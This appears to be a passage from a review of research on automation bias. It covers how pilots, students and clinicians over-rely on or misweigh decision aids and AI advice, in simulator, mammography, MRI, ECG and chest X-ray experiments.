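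On average, the aid still helped. Students with it gave about 11 more correct responses over the 88 events it handled properly, and about 6 fewer over the 12 it did not. That is a gain of 0.13 correct responses per event when the aid worked and a loss of 0.52 when it failed. If students had kept responding the same way, the aid would have done more harm than good once it failed on more than about 20% of events. But they might have relied less on a worse aid, which would raise that threshold.

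The students underestimated the aid's reliability. They estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. But students who felt that it made them more accurate or relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer. Skitka claims the opposite about perceived reliability in the text, but the correlations in her table support this reading. The students gave these ratings after the session, so the ratings may partly reflect how they had used the aid.

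### Crews, warnings and professional pilots

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested whether a second person also protects against automation bias, using the same flight task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" flew and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

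The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported this result in their journal article on the experiment. The arithmetic competed for the co-pilots' attention, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from a second person whose only job is to check. It is also weak evidence about double reading of mammograms, in which two people can each form an opinion independently.

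The same experiment compared three kinds of training. In the ordinary training, students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges. A second group was told that they must check, and a third was also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Students followed an average of 3.84 of the 6 wrong instructions after the ordinary training, 3.31 after being told they must check, and 2.59 after also learning about the errors. Only the training about errors made a statistically significant difference, and students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no detectable effect.

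None of the training changed omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. This is likely because nothing on the screen shows when the aid has failed to announce an event, whereas an on-screen instruction gives students a definite moment to check. Students had to watch continuously to avoid omission errors, and the joystick task already took up much of their attention.

Professional pilots make these errors too. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported an experiment with pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. They tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In an unplanned analysis, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. However, conscientious pilots may be more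 likely both to feel accountable and to check, so the result doesn't establish that an employer could reduce errors by encouraging a sense of accountability.

When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to remember cues they would have expected but that had not been present. People interviewed about why they accepted advice can therefore give a sincere but false account, which is a good reason to record what they look at.

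### Status information and recommended actions

Some aids only report a problem, while others recommend a response or carry it out. Researchers say an aid has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a given step or also covers later steps.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots in a simulator had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back of the aircraft. One aid reported where the ice was and left the response to the pilot. Another also recommended what to do. When the information was correct, both aids raised the number of correct decisions well above the unaided level. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than without an aid, often because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted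 it. The drop in performance between accurate and inaccurate information was larger for the aid that recommended actions.

Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated command-and-control task, where wrong advice reduced decision accuracy most when the aid recommended one choice as the best. These results fit the experiment on radiology residents and breast cases, in which wrong risk estimates reduced accuracy more for choosing the next step than for assigning the category. But the residents saw the same estimate for both judgements, so that experiment varied the task and not the degree of automation.

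### Recording each check in AutoCAMS

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a space capsule, which normally regulates oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails. A master alarm then comes on and an automated aid names the fault. The alarm stays red until the operator orders the right repair. She also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so checking the aid competes with other work.

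The readings that the operator needs to check a diagnosis, such as a tank level, a flow rate or a graph of recent values, are hidden until she clicks on them. Each then stays visible for ten seconds. Because she has to click to see a reading, the log contains every one she opened before ordering the repair. The investigators work out in advance which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis, usually two to four, and measure complacency by the share of these that she opens. This measure does not depend on whether the aid was right, so they can detect complacency before it leads to an error.

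Manzey and colleagues used AutoCAMS to compare three aids with unaided work. They trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand and assigned 14 to each group. One aid only named the fault, another also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The investigators told students with an aid that it was not perfectly reliable and warned them to check every diagnosis.

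Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. While the aids were correct, students using them diagnosed nearly all faults correctly, and students without an aid diagnosed about 91% correctly. When the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 students using one (43%) followed it, while 1 of the 14 students without an aid (7%) misdiagnosed the same fault. The aid's wrong diagnosis therefore accounts for roughly 36 of the 43 percentage points.

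The commission error rate was 43% with the aid that named the fault, 50% with the one that listed actions, and 36% with the one that carried out the repair. Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference, but with 14 students in each arm they could have missed a large one. The 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 73% for the 50% rate and 16% to 61% for the 36% rate. The results are compatible with Sarter and Schroeder's, both because of this uncertainty and because the experiments measured different outcomes. All three AutoCAMS aids gave the same wrong diagnosis, and the investigators counted how many students accepted it, whereas the icing experiment measured the response that followed.

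The degree of automation affected how students checked. With the most automated aid, they ordered the correct repair after about 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two. For the most complex faults, they also skipped more of the steps needed to confirm the diagnosis, particularly those that involved adjusting the system and watching what happened. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), participants checked more with the more automated aid. But that aid waited a fixed time for a veto before it acted, so participants could not save time by approving quickly.

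Students also skipped more of the necessary checks when checking took more effort. Across the three arms, they completed 97.6% of these checks when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system.

### Three routes to a commission error

A person may follow a wrong diagnosis because she doesn't check it, because she sees the contrary evidence and discounts it, or because she looks at the evidence without taking it in. All three lead to the same wrong repair, so researchers cannot tell them apart by counting errors. They can at least use the click records to identify the people who failed to check.

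Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 7 had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the error. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who accepted the diagnosis spent no longer than usual, as if they had seen nothing surprising.

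To find out what such people had noticed, the investigators ran another experiment with 88 engineering students, all using the most automated aid. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first described it in *Misuse of automation* in 2010. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong. The investigators then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings related to one another.

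Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

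Reichenbach and colleagues call the third route a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. This explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is what four people remembered. They may have noticed the low flow, accepted the diagnosis, and later remembered a value that fitted it, much as the airline pilots remembered cues that had never appeared. The lack of any slowing in the earlier experiment makes this memory error less likely but does not rule it out.

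The mix of routes affects which remedies could work. A rule requiring people to open every reading would address only the first of the three routes. An audit that recorded only which readings people had opened would have missed 11 of the 18 students who made the error in the first experiment.

### Attention and feedback

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, traces both problems to attention and adds that their strength depends on the person, the situation and the automation. In their account, a student who never opens a reading is similar to one who looks at it without taking it in, since both have withdrawn attention from checking. The account fits less well with someone who knows that the evidence contradicts the aid and follows it anyway, but only one of the 11 students clearly did that.

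Manzey and colleagues add two feedback loops to explain how reliance develops. Each correct diagnosis increases trust and makes checking seem less necessary. Skipping a check usually does no harm, which reinforces the habit. A failure reverses the process, and they expect one failure to have a much stronger effect than one success.

Their second experiment tested this by varying what happened before the final wrong diagnosis. Half the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some then saw 5 correct diagnoses and others 20. An early failure sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The effect on checking did not fade in the same way. Over the longer session, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Trust ratings alone would have missed this continuing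 effect.

The final wrong diagnosis misled 9 of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure (20%) and 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%). This supports the idea that seeing a failure makes people more careful, though the evidence is not strong with only 11 errors. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.05.

The idea that a long run of success makes people careless has less support. Among students with no earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. The difference is not significant, and it is in the opposite direction from the prediction. Trust rose with repeated success, but a session of about two hours may be too short for this to affect errors.

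### Whether practice with failures helps

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Two experiments published in 2008, both using AutoCAMS, had compared a warning that failures could occur with a more demanding kind of training, in which people practise with an aid that actually fails.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports results from 23 engineering students. About half trained with an aid that raised no alarm for 2 of 10 faults, and they received feedback on their own fault detection after each practice run. The rest trained with an aid that detected all ten. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

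At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only received a warning failed to notice the fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. At the second missed alarm, the rates were 22% and 18%. The first group seems to have learned about as much from one miss during the test as the others had learned from practice.

Practice with missed alarms had no detectable effect on commission errors. Across both arms, 74% of students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and about four in five of those had not fully checked it. Students who had practised with missed alarms opened more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14. But once the aid had named a fault, they checked its diagnosis no more thoroughly than the other students did. Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with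 89% among those who rejected it.

The companion experiment had 24 participants and used wrong diagnoses as the failures in training. According to Bahner and colleagues, people who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system more often when the aid reported no fault. Both experiments suggest that people become more careful about the particular function they have seen fail, which Lee and See call functional specificity. This is reasonable if one function really is less reliable than another, but it is a problem when someone has not yet encountered the other kind of failure.

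| Intervention | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction that users must check (Skitka) | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| "Verify" shown with each instruction (Skitka) | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Explanation of automation bias and how to avoid it (Skitka) | No detectable effect | 2.59 of 6, against 3.84 after ordinary training |
| Practice with missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | 18% at the first miss, against 80% | No detectable effect |
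| One earlier wrong diagnosis (Manzey and colleagues) | Not measured | 4.5%, against 20.4% |

Errors remained after every intervention, so the review's claim is right if "prevented" means eliminated. But explaining the bias reduced commission errors in Skitka's experiment, and an actual failure reduced them in both of the AutoCAMS experiments in the table, so the claim is too pessimistic if it means that training makes no difference. Telling people to check achieved little. All of these tests took place within hours or days of the training, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts.

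The AutoCAMS results also show that a single rate of automation bias means little without details of the experiment. In the companion experiment, 21% of people followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 74% in the experiment with missed alarms, although both used the same simulator and similar aids. In the later experiments, the share ranged from 4.5% among students who had seen an earlier failure to 50% in one of the three arms with different aids.

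### What carries over to diagnosis

The distinction between omission and commission errors probably applies to diagnostic assistants, because they also have several functions that can fail in different ways. A radiologist who has seen many false marks may examine each new mark carefully and still pay too little attention to the unmarked parts of the scan. An experiment that presents only false marks would not detect this inattention. Researchers need to test whether practising with both kinds of failure helps clinicians.

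Looking at information without taking it in is also a plausible risk in image reading, since a radiologist can have the whole scan open and still miss what is visible on it. Logs of which images she opened would not reveal this, just as the AutoCAMS click records did not.

The largest difference is how much a person can trust her own check. Students in the flight task knew that the gauges were always correct, so following the aid against them was always a mistake and a clear case of automation bias. A clinician's own reading is uncertain. If she can't tell whether her reading or that of more accurate software is correct, she may do best to follow the software every time, like the clinician judging condition B, even though she will sometimes abandon a correct answer.

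Checking was also quick and easy in the simulators. An AutoCAMS operator could usually find out whether the assistant was right with two to four clicks, in well under a minute. A radiologist can easily look at a scan again, but if she remains unsure, she may need a CT scan, a follow-up MRI or an invasive angiogram, with delay and risk for the patient. Sometimes it is right to accept the assistant's advice without further checks. The students in AutoCAMS skipped more checks when checking took more steps, so clinicians may well check less when it means another test, but the simulator results cannot be used to predict how much less.

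Feedback is slower in medicine too. In AutoCAMS, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so students soon found out that the aid had misled them. A radiologist who accepts a wrong "no aneurysm" may not find out unless the artery bleeds, so she has fewer chances to learn from the kind of failure that made students more careful. Clinicians also use the same software for months or years, whereas Manzey and colleagues could give students only a few hours to develop trust in the aid. They acknowledge that it is hard to know how this affected the size of the effects they measured.

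## Image and ECG reading experiments with wrong advice

Clinicians reading real scans have no gauge that is always correct, and good software makes mistakes too rarely to study them as they occur. Many investigators therefore decide in advance which cases will carry wrong advice, then compare clinicians' answers on those cases with their answers on other cases, or on the same cases without advice.

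Some investigators write the advice themselves and present it as AI output. Others alter the output of a real program, or collect mistakes that a product has already made. Real mistakes tend to occur on misleading images, such as one of a looping vessel that resembles an aneurysm. An invented error may appear on an image where the right answer is obvious, so a careful reader has a better chance of catching it.

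### Mammograms with the wrong category

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right category when the advice was right | Right category when the advice was wrong |
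|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop of about 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists is not the effect of wrong advice alone. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the investigators acknowledged not testing the radiologists without AI. If, for example, the inexperienced group would have got 65% right without AI on both sets of images, then right advice raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 45. The 12 mammograms may also have been harder or easier than the other 28. A radiologist who chose the wrong category did not necessarily choose the one the system suggested.

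The comparison between experience groups is sounder, because everyone read the same mammograms. The groups did about equally well when the advice was right, but when it was wrong the very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many right as the inexperienced. Some of that gap might have appeared on those 12 mammograms even without the advice. When the system suggested too high a category, which could lead to unnecessary tests, the inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the investigators' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 in the other groups.

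It is unclear which way the artificial set-up pushed the results. Ten correct suggestions in a row encourage trust, but a 30% error rate gives an alert reader reason to withdraw it. Sánchez grades evidence from simulated reading experiments as only a "signal", meaning it suggests hypotheses for stronger studies to test.

A later experiment introduced smaller errors into the output of a real AI system. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The team moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. The radiologists followed the altered recommendations in 65 of 180 readings (36%) when they saw the advice before making their own decision, and in 34% when they saw it afterwards.

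Both experiments used mammograms, BI-RADS-type categories and advice that was wrong 30% of the time, but they counted different things. Pesapane's team counted readings that followed the altered advice and reported 36%. Dratsch and colleagues counted every reading with the wrong category and reported 55% to 80%, depending on the reader's experience. The experiments also differed in their readers and in the size of the planted errors.

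Pesapane's 36% fell to 18% when the radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. But they did the heatmap readings last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The benefit was also smaller in the adjusted analysis than in the raw counts, with an odds ratio of 0.56, which corresponds to a fall from 36% to about 24%.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

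Showing readers a wrong category tests for commission errors. Much of the groundwork on omission errors comes from researchers at City University London, who studied an older generation of breast screening software that only marked areas for the reader to judge. Earlier evaluations had found this software helpful or neutral on average. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reports that it prevented errors by some readers on some cases and caused errors by some readers on others. Some of the harm occurred among readers who said they distrusted the software, so complacency does not adequately explain it.

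Alberdi and colleagues propose three ways in which a missing mark can lead to a missed cancer. The reader may search the unmarked parts of the image less thoroughly. She may find a suspicious area but decide not to recall the woman because the software left it unmarked, even though the software's instructions forbade this. Or she may start to demand stronger signs of cancer before recalling anyone whose image has no mark.

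That last change can be sensible. A screening programme can recall only a limited number of women, and marks tend to increase recalls, so a reader may need to be stricter about unmarked areas. She could then find more cancers overall while missing a few borderline ones that she would have caught without the software. She may also dismiss a correct mark if it appears among several obviously false ones.

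*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent test of these ideas because the investigators tracked the eyes of the ten British readers whose detection of unmarked cancers fell from 71% to 39%. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. Of the 60 cases, the software correctly marked 26 cancers, missed 14, falsely marked 14 cases without cancer and correctly left 6 unmarked, so it was wrong in 47% of cases.

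Readers correctly cleared 39% of the falsely marked cases with the software and 21% without it, contrary to what automation bias would predict. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without the software. The software marked three areas but scored them only 10 to 35 out of 100, and just two readers then marked anything for recall. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance.

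Readers recalled fewer women in both groups of cases when they had the software. Either a stricter threshold or a general drift towards fewer recalls between sessions would explain both changes. Drift can't be ruled out because everyone read without the software first and with it six weeks later, and no comparison group repeated the reading unaided.

The eye tracking only weakly supports the idea that readers searched less with the software. On the unmarked cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with it and 0.47 without it. That difference is small compared with the fall of 32 percentage points in detection, although even a few lost fixations would matter if they would have landed on the cancer. Fixations were also 0.02 seconds shorter, on falsely marked cases according to Taib and colleagues' conference abstract, but on missed cancers according to AuntMinnie.

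Another eye-tracking study, described in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, found that AI improved detection and drew readers' attention to suspicious areas. The two findings are compatible because drawing attention to marked areas helps when the marks are right but can leave less attention for a cancer elsewhere.

### False marks on brain arteries

The aneurysm experiment used real mistakes by a commercial product. Kim and colleagues found them by searching the reports of a radiology practice that routinely used the software. Five of the ten false marks were on vessel loops, three on infundibula and two on small perforating branches. The search probably favoured mistakes that a radiologist had noticed and mentioned, so the set may contain too few of the false marks most likely to fool a radiologist.

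The residents requested 12 more follow-up MRIs for falsely marked spots with the software than without it, but their sensitivity for aneurysms rose from 69% to 100%, or about 11 more detections across 36 readings of an aneurysm. In this set of patients, each extra detection came with about one unnecessary MRI request.

That ratio would be much worse in routine use. The hypothetical tool marks 18 of 20 aneurysms among 1,000 people and wrongly marks 98 others. If residents reacted to it as they did in the experiment, they would request about 39 extra MRIs and find about six more aneurysms. They would follow false marks at the same rate in both settings, but the different mix of patients would make a trade-off that looked good in the experiment doubtful in routine use.

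All three experience groups read faster with the software, and the average time per scan fell from 179 to 136 seconds. Kim and colleagues selected cases because the software had made false marks on them, not because it had missed aneurysms, so the experiment gives little evidence on whether faster readers would overlook an aneurysm that the software missed.

### Knee ligament tears and the chance of being misled

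In 2023, researchers at Peking University Third Hospital reported an experiment that kept the software's errors at their natural rate. Forty clinicians used 200 MRI scans to diagnose the condition of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart and in random order. Nine of the clinicians were sports medicine experts, 16 were sports medicine trainees, and 15 were orthopaedic surgeons without that training. The table gives the share of the 8,000 pairs of readings that had each outcome.

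| Answer without AI | Answer with AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 79.9% | 5.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The software was right in about 91% of readings. Clinicians were right in 87.2% without it and 96.4% with it, so the two together were more accurate than either alone. Relative AI reliance was 0.97 and relative self-reliance was 0.76.

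The researchers counted 132 readings in which the advice was wrong and the clinician's answer changed from right to wrong. These were 1.7% of all readings, 24% of the opportunities to be misled, and 45.5% of the 290 errors clinicians made with AI.

Some of these changes were probably ordinary inconsistency. When a clinician's unaided answer and the AI's advice were both wrong, the clinician still answered correctly in the AI session 38% of the time, so clinicians were evidently unsure about these scans. Across all scans with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 77% without AI to 67% with it. This net loss of 10 percentage points is a more cautious estimate of the harm than the 24% rate.

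The general orthopaedic surgeons gained most from the software and were also misled most often. On average, the AI corrected 36.1 of each surgeon's 200 readings and misled the surgeon on 4.5. The averages for each expert were 4.4 and 1.6. In interviews afterwards, every clinician the researchers asked denied that the AI had misled them.

In an account by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests reducing automation bias by showing how probable each AI output is. Researchers had already tried something similar in the knee experiment. They showed clinicians how often the software had been right at each level of output in earlier tests, and warned them not to depend on low-confidence advice. Clinicians still did worse with the AI than without it in a range where the displayed confidence was only 25%.

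The researchers then modelled the chances that the software would correct or mislead a clinician. Their model used the software's output (from 0 to 1), the clinician's group, and the scan's difficulty, measured by the share of the 40 clinicians who had misread it unaided. For outputs between about 0.10 and 0.88, the least conclusive range, the model predicted that clinicians would be misled more often than corrected. Only 16 of the 200 scans fell in this range.

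The researchers estimate that withholding the advice on those 16 scans would cut misled readings from 132 to 77, corrected readings from 833 to 806, and total errors from 290 to 265. The idea is promising, but the estimate is probably optimistic because the researchers chose the range and tested it on the same readings. They also simulated the change by substituting each clinician's unaided answer, which by definition removes every misled reading inside the range.

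### Wrong diagnoses printed on ECGs

Most ECG machines offer an automated diagnosis with the tracing. In an experiment from the late 2010s, 15 cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties interpreted 100 ECGs under three conditions: with no automated diagnosis, with one, and with four. Half of the single diagnoses were deliberately wrong. Accuracy rose when the single diagnosis was correct and fell when it was wrong. Offering four diagnoses also improved accuracy.

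A program with a 50% error rate may do no better than chance when the only possible answers are "tear" and "no tear". An ECG, however, can have dozens of possible diagnoses, so a suggestion that is right half the time can be more reliable than an uncertain reader's own guess, and following it can be reasonable.

Wrong advice can also change the treatment doctors recommend without changing their diagnosis. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine a short case history and an ECG, with or without a wrong computer interpretation. The wrong interpretation had no detectable effect on how they read the ECG. But 30% of the residents who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others.

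Among residents who thought the ECG showed ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, the figures were 54% and 25%. Southern and Arnsten conclude that studies that score only the interpretation will underestimate the harm. Their evidence comes from a single ECG, so the size of the effect may be specific to that case. However, wrong risk estimates also harmed breast-imaging residents' management choices more than the categories they assigned.

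Error rates in practice depend heavily on what investigators count as an error. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 primary care patients in Sweden whom the software had diagnosed with one of these two rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was false in 89 of them (9%). Physicians left 36 of the false diagnoses uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants they should not have had. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* counted any kind of mistake and found at least one on more than a third of the ECGs from 526 patients. A planted error rate of 50% is therefore more than five times the rate in the Swedish study, but not far above the rate in the study that counted every mistake.

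### Pooled estimates

In a 2012 review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled such experiments into one figure for many tasks, and estimated that wrong computer advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. They put the rate of negative consultations, in which a user changes a correct decision to a wrong one after receiving advice, at 6% to 11%. The review predates the AI systems now in clinical use.

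The 26% is a relative increase, so the absolute increase depends on how often clinicians would have been wrong anyway. It would raise a 10% error rate to 12.6% and a 50% error rate to 63%. Results from individual experiments can also be far from the pooled value. In the knee experiment, errors on scans with wrong advice rose from 23% to 33%, a relative increase of about 43%. Among the British readers, errors on unmarked cancers rose from 29% to 61%, more than doubling.

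A more recent analysis of 52 studies compared clinicians, AI, and the two together. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the combinations beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. In many of those studies, the AI alone was probably at least as good as the combination, which would mean that clinicians were rejecting good advice as well as accepting bad advice. The opinion column does not identify the analysis or break down its results by disease.

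### Why the rates do not rank diseases

The figures in the table have little in common, so they don't establish that automation bias is worst in mammography and mildest in knee MRI.

| Experiment | Cases with wrong advice | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram categories (Dratsch and colleagues) | 30% | Wrong final category, among readings with wrong advice | 55% to 80%, by experience |
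| Mammogram categories (AuntMinnieEurope) | 30% | Altered advice followed, when shown first | 36% |
| Unmarked breast cancers (Taib and colleagues) | 47% | Unmarked cancers missed | 61%, against 29% unaided |
| Brain aneurysm (Kim and colleagues) | 50% | MRI requested for a falsely marked spot, all readers | 40%, against 27% unaided |
| Knee ligament tear | 9% | Right answer changed to wrong after wrong advice, among all readings | 1.7% |
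| ECG (Southern and Arnsten) | One ECG | Revascularisation recommended | 30%, against 10% without the wrong interpretation |

The share of wrong advice alone can reverse such a ranking. If the knee software had been wrong in 30% of readings and the clinicians had reacted to each error as before, the 1.7% rate would have been about 5.5%. Rates also depend on how automation bias is defined. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted every match with wrong advice as automation bias, including answers the residents might have given unaided.

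The difficulty of the cases also matters. Even without software, the British readers cleared only 21% of the falsely marked mammograms, so those cases were already deceptive. Clinicians have more reason to defer when they are unsure, and Alberdi and colleagues found signs that readers relied more on the older software when a cancer was hard to detect. A disease represented by difficult images will therefore appear to produce more automation bias than one represented by easy images, even if the disease itself has no effect.

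Prevalence can change the reader's threshold before any advice appears. Someone who realises that half the cases are cancers may recall more readily, which would increase errors after false marks and reduce errors after missing marks. To study this problem, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists reread mammograms from routine screening, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and later with it. They could also compare these readings with the original screening assessments of the same images.

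### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A comparison of two conditions should have the same clinicians judge both, with advice that takes the same form and is wrong equally often. Each condition should include both false alarms and misses, in the same proportions, because the British readers reacted to the two in opposite ways. The prevalence and the number of possible answers should match too. Investigators could match the difficulty of the wrong-advice cases using the knee researchers' measure, the share of clinicians who misread each case unaided. They would then report the share of right answers that became wrong after wrong advice, and subtract the share that become wrong when clinicians reread the cases without AI.

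An experiment that matched conditions on factors such as how often the software errs would test whether clinicians defer more on one condition than on another. It would not show for which condition deference harms more patients, because matching removes differences that matter in a clinic. Chest X-rays would suit this comparison because one clinician can judge several findings on the same film.

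## Chest X-ray experiments that measure reliance finding by finding

A single chest X-ray can show air around a lung, an enlarged heart and a broken rib. Many AI tools give a separate probability for each finding, and investigators can ask the radiologist to do the same. The radiologist, patient and software are then the same for every finding, so they can't explain why the radiologist relies on the AI more for one finding than for another. That difference could still come from how rare or difficult each finding is, or from how accurately the AI detects it.

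### Probabilities from 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) reports the largest experiment of this kind, in which 227 radiologists read X-rays from 324 patients. The AI was CheXpert, a research model from 2019 that uses only the image. Radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history (the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. For each finding, they used a slider to give the probability that it was present. Unless they had ruled the finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

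Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeat readings. The other 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Because many chest findings have no definitive test, accuracy was measured as agreement with five experienced chest radiologists. A finding counted as present if the average probability they assigned to it was above 50%.

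The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a pale area where the lung should look dark) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. For these findings, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with a finding above patients without it. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but on average they came no closer to the experts' verdict. Seeing the clinical history brought them 4% closer to that verdict.

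Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent but got worse when the AI's predicted probability was in the middle range, so their average performance stayed flat. Similarly, in the knee MRI experiment, clinicians were more likely to be misled than corrected when the software's output was inconclusive.

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on the reference diagnosis. When the investigators used the other participants' judgements as the reference, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of radiologists. The finding that AI brought no large average benefit depends less on the reference, since the effect ranged from a slight gain to a slight loss across the alternatives.

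### The Bayesian benchmark step by step

To find out why good advice didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist with an ideal reader who correctly combines that radiologist's opinion with the AI's. The calculation uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent.

1. Start with the radiologist's own odds. If she thinks an opacity is 20% likely, they are 0.25.
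2. Consider only X-rays that would have left her with the same opinion. Among these, work out how many times more common the AI's score is when the opacity is present than when it is absent. This is the likelihood ratio.
3. Multiply the two. With a likelihood ratio of 6, the odds become 1.5, a probability of 60%.

The second step is difficult because nobody can observe exactly what the radiologist saw in the image. The investigators used the probabilities she gave for all the findings without AI as a stand-in. They trained a statistical model to predict the experts' verdict from those probabilities and the AI's. The method required readings of the same patient with and without AI, which only 68 of the radiologists provided.

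They described departures from the ideal with two weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

An ideal reader has b = 1 and d = 1. The paper calls it automation neglect when a reader gives the AI too little weight relative to her own opinion (b < d), and automation bias when she gives it too much (b > d). This definition of automation bias is narrower than the usual one because it concerns how much weight the reader gives the advice, not whether the advice was wrong.

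### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

In the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. With those values, the radiologist who began at 20% and saw advice with a likelihood ratio of 6 would end at about 32%, well below 60%.

Underweighting alone cannot explain why AI made some readings worse. If d is 1, a reader who underweights the AI moves in the right direction but not far enough, so she changes a decision only when the ideal reader would too. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also mistakenly treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both come from the same image.

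Suppose a radiologist estimates a 50% chance of an opacity and the AI gives 30%. On X-rays suspicious enough for her to say 50%, the AI usually gives more than 30% if an opacity is really there, so its score is evidence against an opacity in this patient and she should lower her estimate. With the estimated weights, she would instead raise it to about 56%, because 30% looks like evidence for an opacity when only about 15% of patients have one.

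Ignoring the overlap reversed the direction of the evidence in an estimated 22.5% of readings, and in those the AI made radiologists less accurate. The AI helped in the estimated 25.1% of readings where ignoring the overlap neither changed the direction of the evidence nor made it look stronger than it was. In the remaining readings, the direction was right but the evidence looked too strong, and radiologists did slightly worse with AI.

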